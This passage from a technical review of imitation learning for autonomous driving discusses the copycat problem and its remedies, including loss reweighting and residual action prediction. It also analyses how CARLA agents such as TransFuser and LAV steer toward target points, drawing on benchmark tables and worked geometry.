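Copying and inertia may need different repairs. Removing past frames keeps the network from copying a moving car's last action, but inertia remains as long as the network can tell that the car is stopped. The speed-prediction branch of CILRS was meant to address inertia, and a policy with this branch can still copy if it also receives past frames. Wen and colleagues (2021) used the branch in all their CARLA policies, and adding past frames to plain cloning still lowered the success rate in the tests with ego speed as an input.

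### Hiding the previous action

One of the earlier remedies is to withhold the past from the network in some training examples. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale did this with ChauffeurNet, a driving network that receives the car's past poses (its earlier positions and headings). According to Zhou, Shi and Li's *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), Bansal and colleagues removed the past poses from half of the training examples so that the network had to rely on other cues. In the other half, copying still lowered the loss, and the past poses are always available at test time, which may be why the method helps only sometimes. De Haan and colleagues found that randomly dropping inputs improved results in MountainCar and Hopper but worked much less well than selecting the right inputs.

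Wen and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the previous action from the network's internal features instead. In their policy, an encoder *E* turns the observation history into a feature vector *e*, and a decoder *F* turns *e* into an action. During training, a third network *D*, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from *e*. The encoder is trained to produce features that let the decoder predict the current action but prevent the adversary from predicting the previous one.

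Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, since the current action is usually the same and the decoder could no longer predict it. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the current action:

$$\min_{E,F}\ \max_{D}\ \ \mathcal{L}\big(F(e_t),\, a_t\big) - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(D(e_t, a_t),\, a_{t-1}\big)$$

Here *a* is the expert's action, 𝓛 is the prediction error and α sets the strength of the adversary. When the previous and current actions are the same, the adversary can predict the previous action from the current one alone, so leaving out the previous action helps the encoder only when the two differ. The penalty therefore acts mostly on frames where the expert changed its action. The full method also adds noise to *e* and penalizes the encoder for the amount of information it passes on, which discourages it from keeping unnecessary information.

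This worked well on the simulated robots. The average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 for Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 for Walker2D, a two-legged robot, while the experts earned 1,780 and 2,428. The input there was joint positions, though, and Wen and colleagues reported no significant improvement yet with images. The same group's CARLA tests confirmed this weakness.

### Giving more weight to frames where the action changes

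Wen and colleagues (2021) left the network alone and changed the loss. If copying pays because changes are rare, making them count for more should make copying pay less. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small network to predict each expert action from the preceding actions only, without images. This is the best available copying policy.
2. Measure its squared error on every recorded frame. The error is high where the expert did something that the previous actions did not foreshadow, such as setting off at a green light.
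3. Train the driving policy as usual, but multiply the loss on the high-error frames. In CARLA, the top 10% of frames count five times as much as the others.

In the pedestrian example, the frame where braking starts now has a weight of 5 out of a total of 140, so the copying policy's average error rises from 0.01 to about 0.036. The image-reading policy's squared error is still 0.0121, so it now has the lower training loss. With the L1 loss, that would be true only if its average error were less than 0.036.

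They tested this on NoCrash in dense traffic, using the recordings and the network of Codevilla and colleagues. Policies with a history received the current frame and six past ones. They trained each policy three times and tested each trained version three times on 100 episodes. They ran the whole comparison both with and without ego speed as an input. One comparison method, DAgger, adds to the recordings by repeatedly letting the policy drive, asking the expert what it would have done in the situations that come up, and adding the answers to the training data. The table shows success rates in percent.

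| Method | With ego speed | Without ego speed |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| History, plain cloning | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| History, random dropping of past frames | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| History, adversarial removal | 35.7 | 27.4 |
| History, DAgger with 120,000 expert answers | 35.2 | 28.3 |
| History, more weight on changes | 43.4 | 36.8 |

When the policy was given ego speed, adding past frames to plain cloning lowered its score by about 10 points, and putting extra weight on changes in action recovered the loss. The weighting did not improve the score beyond that of the single-frame policy, although it reduced collisions from 48 to 43 per 100 episodes. Wen and colleagues suspect that in these recordings, made mostly in light traffic, the car's own speed is the main thing a single image lacks, so past frames add little once the policy has the speed. Without ego speed, past frames help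 a lot, and the weighting adds another 11 points.

The errors on held-out recordings explain the drop in the first column. On frames where the action changes, the plain policy with a history had a higher error than the single-frame policy (4.8 against 4.2, in hundredths). Its error was lower on the remaining frames (1.0 against 1.2), which make up most of the data, so its overall error was also lower. The weighted policy had the lowest error on the changes but the highest overall. Across the three policies, the lower the overall error, the worse the driving.

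Without ego speed, the weighted policy also had the lower *unweighted* error, even on its training data (1.7 against 2.2), although plain cloning optimised that error directly. So a policy can learn to copy the previous action even when another policy would fit the recordings better. Wen and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is easy for the optimiser to find and that training then settles there, a case the condition with ε does not cover.

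To check for copying in CARLA, Wen and colleagues repeated the predictability test from 2020, which predicts a driver's actions from its earlier ones. The prediction error was 1.60 for the expert. For plain cloning with a history, it was 0.97 with ego speed and 0.74 without, and for the weighted policy it was 1.19 with ego speed and 1.31 without. By this measure, the weighted policy copies less than the plain one but more than the expert. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is indirect. A car that stands still for a minute produces perfectly predictable actions, whether it got stuck through copying or through failing to recognise a green light.

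Giving more weight to the wrong frames can lower the success rate. With ego speed, the rate fell to 20.3% when the expert's actions were grouped into six types and the rare types got more weight. It fell to 3.0% when successive rounds of training gave more weight to whatever the policy got wrong.

### Predicting the change instead of the action

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, redesigned the network so that the history reaches the decision only through a narrow channel. It has two streams. The memory stream receives the current and past frames and learns to predict the residual, which is the difference between the expert's current action and its previous one:

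$$r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$$

The policy stream predicts the action itself, using only the current frame and the memory stream's internal features. During training, a stop-gradient prevents the policy stream's errors from adjusting the memory stream. Without it, training could turn the memory stream back into a detector of the previous action.

In the pedestrian example, the residual is 0 on 99 frames and −1 on the frame where braking starts. Knowing that the previous action was "accelerate" does not help much in predicting this, while the pedestrian's appearance does. Chuang and colleagues derive the objective from information theory. They want features *m* that say as much as possible about the current action beyond what the previous action already says, which is the conditional mutual information *I*(*m*; *a_t* | *a_{t−1}*). This is hard to optimise directly, but it has a lower bound:

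$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \ \ge\ H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t)$$

*H* is entropy, the remaining uncertainty about a quantity. The first term on the right depends only on the recordings, so training can raise the bound only by reducing the second term, which means predicting the residual from *m* as well as possible. The rarity of changes is still a problem, because a memory stream that always predicted a residual of 0 would be wrong on one frame in the example, just like the copying policy.

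Chuang and colleagues tested all three remedies on NoCrash without ego speed, again using six past frames and training each method three times. The table shows the results per 100 episodes in dense traffic, in the training town and weather.

| Method | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 13.1 | 76.4 | 11.1 |
| History, plain cloning | 34.1 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| History, random dropping of past frames | 35.6 | 45.3 | 20.3 |
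| History, adversarial removal | 31.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 |
| History, DAgger with 150,000 expert answers | 42.7 | 35.0 | 23.0 |
| History, more weight on changes | 41.9 | 33.9 | 24.8 |
| History, residual prediction | 52.0 | 25.0 | 23.3 |

Many of the plain policy's failures were timeouts in which the car stopped for an obstacle and never started again. Dropping past frames reduced these timeouts but increased collisions by half, so the success rate stayed about the same. Residual prediction reduced both timeouts and collisions. In dense traffic in an unfamiliar town, it succeeded in 25.7 episodes, compared with 16.3 for the weighting method and 15.3 for plain cloning, so most episodes still failed.

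To test for copying, they took frames in which the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep driving, then replaced all past frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. A policy that responds to the road should still drive if the road is clear, while one that copies its previous action should stop, because the frames now imply that it was already stopped. Plain cloning switched from driving to stopping in 41% of cases, the weighting method in 23% and residual prediction in 16%. Some of these stops may be reasonable, because if the car was following another one, the frozen frames make the car ahead look stationary too.

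Residual prediction also improved behaviour at traffic lights. With it, 66% of passes through intersections were on green, compared with 42% for the weighting method and 31% for plain cloning.

The ablations support the design more clearly than the theory behind it. Giving plain cloning the same two-stream network, with the full history in both streams, lowered its success rate from 34% to 24%, so the gain does not come from a larger network. But when Chuang and colleagues trained the memory stream to predict the previous action, which it is supposed to leave out, the policy still succeeded in 47% of episodes. This is close to the full method's 52%, given that the result varied by 5 points between training runs. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting the policy's access to the history and making the current image its main input, and less from training the memory stream to predict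 the residual.

### Human gaze and changed goals

More recent work tries to tell the network directly what matters in the image. In Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, the extra information comes from the eyes of human drivers. The researchers recorded 71 minutes of people driving in CARLA along with where they were looking. For each frame, they built a mask that is bright around the point of gaze, with fainter and wider spots for the moments before and after. During training, a second loss term pushes the image network's activations to match this mask:

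$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{GP}$$

The first term is the usual behavior cloning loss, the second measures the gap between the activations and the mask, and λ balances them. The trained agent does not need an eye tracker.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the method on ten Bench2Drive tasks that they chose because causal confusion seemed likely. They report that its improvement over behavior cloning was 76% larger than the next best method's. This figure compares two improvements and does not measure how well the agent drives. A similar gain on the whole benchmark is unlikely, given how they chose the tasks.

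Human gaze should help most when the misleading cue occupies its own part of the image, like a dashboard light or a symbol on a game screen that players ignore. It is less clear that gaze would stop a policy from copying its previous action, because that action can be inferred from how the whole scene shifts between frames, including the cars and pedestrians that a careful driver watches. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that human drivers sometimes look at distractions, which the gaze mask then passes on to the policy.

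Zhou and colleagues built a new benchmark, arguing that earlier evaluations used recordings in which the future follows closely from the past, so a planner could do well by extrapolating. The benchmark runs in their own closed-loop simulator, built around the Waymo Open Dataset of real traffic recordings, rather than in CARLA. Each scenario starts with one second of recorded motion. For the same second, they generate additional goals by searching the map for places the car could reach by going straight, turning or changing lanes, which increased the number of scenarios from 3,888 to about 9,100.

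Zhou and colleagues tested MTR, a network that forecasts six possible trajectories from past motion and the map. On the original scenarios it reached the goal in 51% of cases. On the extended set this fell to 21%, and in 61% of cases the car neither reached its goal nor crashed nor left the road. Copying accounts for only part of the drop. MTR forecasts the most likely future and receives no input showing that the goal has changed. When they always picked the trajectory that ended nearest the goal, the success rate rose to 31%. Some of the remaining gap could also come from the new goals being harder to reach, since no human drove to them.

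Combining MTR's features with reinforcement learning, which rewards the planner for progress and penalizes it for crashes, raised completion on the extended set to 50%. The planner had learned to head for the new goals, but collisions rose from 16% to 22% and departures from the road rose from 9% to 27%.

### When the previous action is worth keeping

Past frames reveal the driver's last action, which often predicts the next one, but they also contain information that a policy needs, such as the car's speed. When Wen and colleagues (2021) tested policies without ego speed as an input, the single-frame policy could not infer how fast it was going. It drove at 35 km/h on average, more than twice as fast as the policies with a history, and collided about 85 times in 100 episodes.

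Removing only the previous action can also discard useful information. When Wen and colleagues (2020) did not give the adversary the current action, the encoder was trained to remove everything about the previous action, including what the two actions share. The reward for HalfCheetah fell from 1,250 to 795, slightly below plain cloning with a history. For Walker2D it made no difference, so the damage depends on the task. Even when the adversary did receive the current action, the method's error in predicting the expert's next action for Hopper was about ten times that of plain cloning, although it earned far more reward.

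Giving more weight to frames where the action changes leaves less for ordinary driving. With ego speed as an input, the error on ordinary frames rose by about a quarter compared with plain cloning. When the weights were too high, some policies could no longer follow their lane. Noisy action labels would cause another problem, because random jumps are as unpredictable as real reactions and would get the same extra weight. Wen and colleagues (2021) mention this risk but did not run into it.

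Chuang and colleagues also tried to drive with the memory stream alone by adding its predicted change to the previous action at each step. This policy failed every episode. They attribute the failure to missing information about the current scene, which the residual target removes along with the previous action. Nothing corrects the sum either, so a small error in one predicted change stays in every later action.

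When a driver brakes for a pedestrian who then disappears behind a parked van, the current image shows an empty road. The driver's last action is then some of the best evidence that someone is about to step out. A policy that has learned to ignore its last action might accelerate unless its features also retain information about the pedestrian. Chuang and colleagues give hidden objects as one reason to use past observations, but they do not report CARLA results for these cases separately.

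## Steering by the target point

TransFuser receives neither ego speed nor past frames, but it does receive a target point (TP) that marks where to go. Jaeger and colleagues found that TransFuser and several other agents use the TP to choose a road, but also steer straight towards it in unfamiliar situations.

The discovery began with unexpectedly high Route Completion (RC) scores. An agent cloned from fixed recordings should suffer from compounding errors over routes of 1.5 km. The usual protection is to train on shifted camera views, but this is harder to implement for waypoints than for steering values, and the leading agents of 2022 did not use it. *TransFuser* rotated the sensor inputs by up to 20 degrees during training, which teaches the agent to correct a wrong heading but not to return from the edge of the lane. Yet the agent completed 93% of the route distance on Longest6 and was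 never recorded straying more than 30 m from the route.

### The expert drives through every target point

CARLA's test harness turns a route into a line of points about a metre apart. At every step, as Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe, the harness gives the agent the position of one of these points relative to the car, along with the point's command. Agents differ in which of the two they use.

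The command is an older signal than the target point. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, used four commands: follow the lane, or go straight, turn left or turn right at the next intersection. Later agents also used commands for changing lanes to the left and right.

Unlike a command, the target point shows where the lane is. The expert plans its path along the same route, so its recorded trajectory passes through every target point. In the tests by Jaeger and colleagues, these points were usually about 30 m apart but could be as far as 50 m apart. Their expert drives at 8 m/s at most and their agent predicts two seconds ahead, so the training labels reach no further than about 16 m. The labelled path therefore passes through a target point 10 m away, while one 40 m away lies beyond the last label and gives only a rough direction.

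Even the rough direction of the target point helps predict the expert's steering. On the 16 LAV routes, the target point lay on the side the expert was steering toward in 93% of the cases where the steering angle exceeded one degree.

TransFuser's output stage also makes the point easy to use. Prakash, Chitta and Geiger (2021), in *Multi-Modal Fusion Transformer for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built it from a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that produces a sequence step by step. It starts from the car's own position, *w*₀ = (0, 0). At each step it receives the last waypoint and the target point *g*, and outputs the offset to the next waypoint:

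$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \delta w_t$$

If every offset points from the previous waypoint towards *g*, the waypoints form a straight line to the target point. Drawing this line requires no camera or LiDAR input.

Prakash and colleagues deliberately fed the point in at this late stage. They argued that it gives the network a prior that makes it easier to learn to follow the path to the goal, which could leave the image network to deal mainly with things like traffic lights. Some tendency to steer towards the point was therefore part of the design. Jaeger and colleagues investigated how much of the driving depended on this tendency.

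### Replacing the target point with a command

Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of their TransFuser reproduction that differed only in whether they received the target point or the navigation command (NC) as the route signal. They also trained a command version on shifted and rotated camera views, to check whether ordinary recovery training could make up for the missing target point. They trained all versions on six towns and tested them on the LAV routes in two others. The ± values show the spread between the three training seeds.

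| Route signal | Shifted and rotated views | Driving Score | Route Completion | Route deviations per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | No | 32 ± 8 | 56 ± 12 | 0.86 |
| Command | Yes | 35 ± 3 | 54 ± 4 | 0.99 |
| Target point | No | 39 ± 9 | 84 ± 7 | 0.00 |

Adding the target point raises Route Completion by 28 points, far more than the spread between seeds. A route deviation ends the run, and no run with the target point had one. The plain command version drove about 0.8 km of each 1.5 km route and deviated 0.86 times per kilometre, so roughly seven in ten of its runs must have ended in a deviation.

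The Driving Score (DS) rose by only 7 points, which is within the spread. An agent that drives further also collects more infractions.

Training on shifted views did not close the gap in Route Completion. This may be because a car that drifted further than the camera's 1 m shift would again face situations not covered in training. It may also be because some deviations were probably wrong turns, which practice at returning to the lane centre would not prevent. "Turn right at the next intersection" leaves some room for error where two side roads lie close together, while a coordinate on the correct road leaves hardly any. Swapping one for the other therefore changes both how precisely the input specifies the road and whether it indicates the lane centre.

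Jaeger and colleagues repeated the swap on AIM, a simpler agent by Prakash and colleagues that has one camera, no LiDAR and no transformers but ends in the same GRU as TransFuser. Route Completion was 50 with the command and 86 with the target point, and deviations fell from 0.96 per kilometre to zero. The Driving Score did not improve (27 with the command and 26 with the target point). The effect on route following evidently does not depend on TransFuser's sensors or how it combines them, but it could still depend on the GRU.

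The agent with the target point did not keep to its lane particularly well either. It hit static objects such as poles about once per kilometre. Since these stand only outside the lanes in CARLA, the agent must have regularly left its lane and then returned.

### Forcing cars out of their lanes

To see how the agents found their way back, Jaeger and colleagues took over the steering and drove the car out of its lane. They tested TransFuser and LAV (Chen and Krähenbühl, 2022, *Learning from All Vehicles*). The waypoints that both agents predicted from there led towards the nearest target point, although the expert's recordings contain no such situation.

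In another example, the car was placed on the sidewalk. TransFuser and TCP, a camera-only agent that also receives target points, predicted waypoints towards the nearby target point and drove back to the lane. The version of TransFuser that receives only commands got stuck on the sidewalk.

Unfamiliar input alone is unlikely to have sent the waypoints to one particular place, and the agent that was not given the target point did not recover. This is good evidence that the target point guides the recovery. But the evidence comes from a handful of pictured scenes, so it does not show how often the agents recover or from how far away.

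*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. The tester starts the car 1, 2 or 3 m to either side of the lane centre, with its heading off by 0, 15 or 30 degrees. The car has recovered if, within 5 seconds and without a collision, it comes within 0.5 m of the centre and 5 degrees of the lane's direction and stays there for a second. Plotting the recovery rate for each starting position would show where recovery starts to fail. Repeating the test with the target point at different distances would show how much recovery depends on the target point.

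Jaeger and colleagues also looked for the target point's influence over whole routes. They trained a variant in which the target point enters a transformer as one token alongside those that describe the scene. On average, 25% of the network's attention went to that token, 16.5 times an even share. But attention is only a rough guide to what determines an output, and an agent needs the route signal anyway to choose a road. Their final agent, TransFuser++, steered to the side on which the target point lay 92% of the time. The expert did so 93% of the time, so the target point predicts good steering well, and the agent's figure does not help distinguish a shortcut from competent driving.

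### Where a straight line to the point leads

Take a car that has drifted 1 m to the right of its lane centre on a straight road, with the target point 10 m ahead. The direction to the point is

$$\arctan(1/10) \approx 5.7^\circ$$

to the left. If the car drives straight towards it, it is half a metre off after 5 m and back on the centre after 10 m.

This correction happens again at every target point, so errors build up over only about 30 m. A car that drifted sideways by 2 cm per metre driven would be 0.6 m off after 30 m. It would still be in its lane, since a car 2 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.75 m to spare on each side. Without correction, the same drift would reach 30 m after 1.5 km, enough to end the run.

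On a bend, the straight line no longer stays on the lane centre. If the bend has radius *R* and the car and the target point are both on the centre, a distance *d* apart, the line between them strays from it by at most about

$$\frac{d^2}{8R}$$

With a radius of 100 m, this is 0.13 m for a point 10 m away and 1.1 m for one 30 m away. The second value is enough to put the side of the car over the lane line.

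At a junction the error becomes dangerous. Suppose the car is 15 m before a 90-degree left turn and the target point lies 15 m beyond it. The expert would drive 15 m straight ahead and then turn, but the direct line to the point runs 45 degrees to the left. On a two-lane road with traffic on the right, the centre of a car following that line would cross the lane line after 1.75 m of forward progress and would be past the opposing lane after 5.25 m. Halfway to the point, it would be 7.5 m from the lane centre of either road, probably on the sidewalk or in a building. Even waypoints tilted only 10 degrees towards the point would take the car's centre into the opposing lane after about 10 m, before the corner.

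Jaeger and colleagues show such cases in an unfamiliar town at night, where TCP and TransFuser predicted waypoints tilted towards a distant target point and drove into the opposing lane. In a right turn with the target point far beyond it, both agents' waypoints left the road. TransFuser also predicts a map of the road as a side task, and in one of these scenes the map was fairly accurate but the waypoints did not follow it. The network had therefore recognised the road, but this information did not reach the stage that predicts the waypoints. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that the cause is the averaging step before that stage, which discards each feature's position in the scene.

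The scoring penalizes a cut corner only lightly. In the example the car is never more than 7.5 m from its route, far below the 30 m limit. *TransFuser* describes the direct penalty, which subtracts the share of the route driven outside the route's lanes from Route Completion. The shortcut across the corner is about 21 m long, so on a 1.5 km route the deduction is about 1.4%. If the car hits nothing, cutting the corner barely lowers the score, whereas missing the turn would end the run. An agent that heads for the next target point when in doubt will therefore usually score better than one that continues in the wrong direction.

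### Earlier results in a new light

LAV uses both kinds of route signal, a command in its first stage and the target point in its second. Chen and Krähenbühl wanted to train on the trajectories of all vehicles near the ego vehicle, but the destinations of those vehicles are unknown. The first stage therefore plans from the scene and a command, and for other vehicles the loss uses whichever command best fits the observed trajectory. The second stage, a refinement network trained only on the ego vehicle, corrects this plan using the scene and the target point. It can run several times in a row, each time correcting the plan from the previous round. Chen and Krähenbühl tested the agent with zero, one and five rounds of refinement on routes in two unfamiliar towns.

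| Rounds of refinement | Driving Score | Route Completion | Infraction Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 35.9 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 21.3 | 85.9 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 45.2 | 91.6 | 0.49 |

They credited the repeated corrections, and added that refinement combines the meaning of the command with the geometry of the goal. Jaeger and colleagues think refinement improves steering mainly because it is the only stage with access to the target point. The Route Completion results fit this explanation well. A single round adds 50 points, and four more rounds, which bring no new input, add only 6.

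Steering for the target point explains the Driving Score gain less well. Of the 32.5 points that refinement adds, about 24 come from rounds two to five, when the agent already had the target point. The Infraction Score nearly doubled over those rounds, so repeated correction must help in some way other than steering for the point. Running the refinement network without the point would show how much the point and the repeated correction each contribute. LAV's waypoints bent towards the point when Jaeger and colleagues forced it out of its lane, which supports their reading of the Route Completion gain.

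The other result is for World on Rails (WOR), from *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl, 2021), which receives commands but no target points. On Longest6 it completed 48% of the route distance, with 0.88 deviations per kilometre. The agents with target points that Jaeger and colleagues compared it with completed between 70% and 94%, with at most 0.08 deviations per kilometre.

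WOR also differs from most of the other agents in choosing among 28 fixed combinations of steering, throttle and brake, with only nine steering positions, instead of predicting waypoints. *TransFuser* had already listed the commands, the fixed actions and the lack of a waypoint controller as likely reasons for WOR's poor route following. Jaeger and colleagues isolated the effect of the route signal by changing only that signal and keeping the waypoints and the controller. TransFuser with commands deviated from its route 0.86 times per kilometre, almost the same rate as WOR. The match is partly coincidence, because the two agents drove different routes, and WOR's were in towns that CARLA makes available for training.

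WOR is a second case in which recovery training did not make up for the missing target point. Chen and colleagues compute how good each action would be from positions, headings and speeds that the recorded car never had, and reward staying in the lane, so that the agent would learn to recover from mistakes without making them. *TransFuser* names WOR as the best agent of its time on NoCrash, which takes place in small towns. Commands may well be enough on simple roads but a handicap on longer routes with several lanes and large junctions.

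In an older comparison on routes of 1 to 2 km in Town05, Prakash and colleagues measured a Route Completion of 61 for AIM and 7 for CILRS, the agent of Codevilla and colleagues. AIM receives target points and outputs waypoints, while CILRS receives commands and outputs steering and pedal values. The command alone probably does not explain why CILRS did so badly, because AIM still reached 50 with commands in the later test, although on other routes. Prakash and colleagues blamed the uneven mix of commands in the training data, and outputting steering and pedal values directly may also have contributed.

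### Route information or a partial map

The target point clearly inflates Route Completion as a measure of how well an agent reads the road. The same networks scored 84 or 86 with its regular corrections from the map but only 50 or 56 without them, so the higher scores don't show that an agent can hold its lane for more than a kilometre unaided. The target point affects the Driving Score much less. Adding it raised that score by 7 points for TransFuser, which could be chance, and not at all for AIM. The shortcut therefore does not explain most of the progress in Driving Score among agents that all receive the point. It mainly distorts comparisons between them and agents that receive commands.

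The target point is arguably a legitimate input. CARLA gives it to every agent, and a car needs route information from some source. Commands are a poor substitute because they don't specify exactly where to turn, so part of the target point's advantage probably comes from information that any navigation system would supply.

A target point marks the middle of the lane, whereas an ordinary navigation device only tells drivers which road to take, and they find the lane by looking. An agent that steers toward target points therefore uses a small piece of a precise road map every 30 m, even if its designers describe it as driving without one, as Chen and Krähenbühl do with LAV. CARLA's rules warn against navigating mainly by these points.

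I think the main question is whether an agent uses the target point only to choose its route or also to position itself within the lane. One could test this by moving the point a metre to the side on a straight road. An agent that relies on the point would follow it, while one that reads the lane markings should keep its position in the lane. The forced-offset scenes suggest that TransFuser and LAV would follow the point, at least when they are already off course. These scenes are weaker evidence about normal driving.

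The distinction matters outside the simulator because steering for the point passes every map error on to the car. Errors in the car's own position have the same effect, since the agent needs that position to locate the point relative to the car. In CARLA, the simulated satellite positioning is off by about 0.7 m on average. If that error were sideways, it would use up nearly all of the 0.75 m that a car has to spare in the lane. Jaeger and colleagues reduced the error to below 0.1 m with a filter that combines the measurements with a model of the car's motion. They tuned the filter by hand on recordings for which the simulator supplied the true position. The map is exact in CARLA, but they caution that this may not hold in real environments.

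Their tests also had no static obstacles in the lanes, so the path to the target point was usually safe apart from other traffic. Newer CARLA routes include blocked lanes, where heading for the lane centre can be wrong even on a straight road. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues still found that their agent was biased towards the target point, including when the point lay inside a static obstacle.

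## Attempts to remove the target-point bias

Jaeger and colleagues, who discovered the target-point bias in 2023, were also the first to try to weaken it. They blamed a step in the network that discards the layout of the scene, and replaced that step. In December 2025, Nguyen and colleagues, a team that includes Jaeger and both 2023 coauthors, reported that the bias remained after this change and blamed the way the agent receives its route.

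### Keeping the layout of the scene

TransFuser's encoder turns the sensor data into a grid of 8 by 8 cells seen from above. In the reproduction by Jaeger and colleagues, the LiDAR input covers 64 by 64 m around the car, so each cell covers a square 8 m wide. Cell *k* holds a list of numbers *f_k* that describe what is there. Training the encoder on side tasks, such as predicting a map of the road, helps make these descriptions accurate.

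Global average pooling then reduces the whole grid to a single list:

$$\bar f = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{k=1}^{64} f_k$$

Swapping any two cells leaves this average unchanged, so a kerb ahead on the left has the same weight, one sixty-fourth, as a kerb behind on the right. The encoder could in principle include each cell's position in its features, so the layout is hard but not impossible to recover from the average. The target point reaches the next stage as two exact coordinates, which makes it much easier to steer by.

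Jaeger and colleagues removed the average and the small network behind it. In their place they put a transformer decoder, a design they took from InterFuser, another CARLA agent. The decoder first adds an encoding *p_k* of the cell's position to each cell's features. It also has one learned query *q* for every waypoint, and each query computes its own weighted average:

$$h_q = \sum_{k} \alpha_{qk}\, v(f_k + p_k)$$

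Here *v* is a learned transformation. The weights α sum to 1 and depend on the query and the cell, so the query for a distant waypoint can draw mainly on the cells where the road continues. Six such layers run in sequence. Their output goes into the same gated recurrent unit (GRU) as before, which still starts from the target point.

### Training on shifted views

The second change was to train on views from the shifted and rotated camera, which replaced the normal view half of the time. The correct waypoints stayed at the lane centre, where the expert had driven. No car could follow this path exactly, because it would have to jump sideways at the start, but the controller turns it into a smooth return to the centre.

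With shifted views, the shortcut also produces errors on straight roads. In a normal frame on a straight road, a straight line to the target point matches the expert's path. If the camera sits 1 m to the right and the target point is 20 m ahead, that line is off by 0.9 m at the first waypoint and still by 0.2 m at the eighth, with waypoints 2 m apart. The average error is 0.55 m. To avoid it, the network has to find the lane centre near the car. Rotation alone doesn't have this effect, because the correct path for a rotated car at the lane centre is still a straight line to the target point.

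Jaeger and colleagues tested both changes on the LAV routes, which are in towns the agents had not seen in training, and on Longest6, which uses the training towns. The ± values again show the spread between training runs, and static collisions are given per kilometre.

| Agent | LAV: Driving Score | LAV: Route Completion | LAV: static collisions | Longest6: Driving Score | Longest6: Route Completion | Longest6: static collisions |
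|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 39 ± 9 | 84 ± 7 | 1.04 | 40 ± 3 | 82 ± 2 | 0.57 |
| Transformer decoder | 43 ± 6 | 93 ± 3 | 0.55 | 57 ± 3 | 90 ± 3 | 0.19 |
| Transformer decoder, shifted views | 49 ± 8 | 90 ± 4 | 0.10 | 66 ± 4 | 94 ± 2 | 0.07 |

On the LAV routes, the Driving Score rose by 4 and then 6 points, which is no more than the spread between training runs. The drop in static collisions is much more convincing, because an agent that hits poles and walls a tenth as often must be leaving its lane far less. On Longest6, each step raised the Driving Score by at least twice the spread, but the agents had already seen those streets in training.

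The collision counts show better lane keeping, but they don't show why. The six-layer transformer is much more powerful than the network it replaced, and it might have steered better even if averaging had done no harm. The evidence about the shortcut comes from pictured scenes. In the night scene where TransFuser's waypoints tilted into the opposing lane, the version with the decoder followed the street. It also stayed on the road in the right turn with a distant target point. Jaeger and colleagues claim only that their changes mitigate the harmful side of the shortcut.

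### Where the bias survived

TransFuser++ contains both repairs. Nguyen and colleagues used it as their baseline and first trained it on recordings from their improved expert. Two kinds of failure remained especially common:

- **Incoherent plans.** When the target point was very far away or in an unusual place, for instance behind the car in a roundabout, the predicted path broke into disconnected pieces that no controller could follow.
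- **Fixation.** When the point lay in a neighbouring lane, the agent steered aggressively towards it and ignored both obstacles and traffic. It did the same when the point lay inside a static obstacle.

Both occurred in clear weather, on open roads and in light traffic, where the agent should have had no trouble seeing the scene or learning from the expert. Nguyen and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the network and its route input.

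The newer tests are also harder on an agent that follows the target point, because they have blocked lanes and more widely spaced points. The 2023 explanation may cover only part of the bias, so the failures of TransFuser++ on these tests don't show that the explanation was wrong. Neither paper combined average pooling with the later route input, a test that would show how much each contributes.

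Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons for the remaining bias. The first is that one point gives too little information about the manoeuvre. If the point is 40 m ahead and 3.5 m to the left, the road may bend gently, or the route may change lanes, either at once or just before the point. The expert has this information because it follows a dense route, with a position every 10 cm according to Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues in *Supplementary Material for LEAD*. The agent has to guess, and a diagonal line to the point is a compromise between the possibilities.

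The other reason is that the target point enters the network too late. In TransFuser++, the planning queries gather information from the scene through six layers, with 256 numbers per query. The result then passes through a single-layer GRU, whose memory of 64 numbers starts from the target point. If the point lies inside a parked truck, only this small unit can weigh the point against the truck. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the GRU instead reinforces the stronger signal, the target point.

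The GRU also sets only the steering. TransFuser++ predicts its target speed separately, without the target point as input. This does no harm on the recorded routes, where the expert's steering and speed always fit each other. But once the car has left its route, it steers sharply toward the target point, and the predicted speed isn't adjusted for that turn. A car that has drifted across a lane could therefore swing back at normal driving speed.

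### Moving the point into the decoder

The new agent, TransFuser v6, handles the target point in four steps:

1. It scales the point's coordinates to lie between −1 and 1, dividing the distance ahead by 200 and the distance to the side by 50.
2. A linear layer turns the two scaled numbers into a token of the same kind as the tokens that describe the scene.
3. The planning queries read this token together with the scene tokens in every layer of the decoder.
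4. The decoder's output gives the path directly, with no GRU behind it.

PlanT 2.0 had already dropped the GRU. The query that predicts speed should now also have access to the target point, which would remove the mismatch between steering and speed.

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the single target point with three: the one the car has just passed, the current one and the next. The two extra points can resolve the ambiguity of the point 40 m ahead and 3.5 m to the left. If the previous point lies in the car's own lane and the next one continues along the left lane, the route changes lanes.

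The table shows the Driving Score after each change, averaged over three trainings with one test run each.

| Agent | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| With GRU, one target point | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| Without GRU, one target point | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| Without GRU, three target points | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

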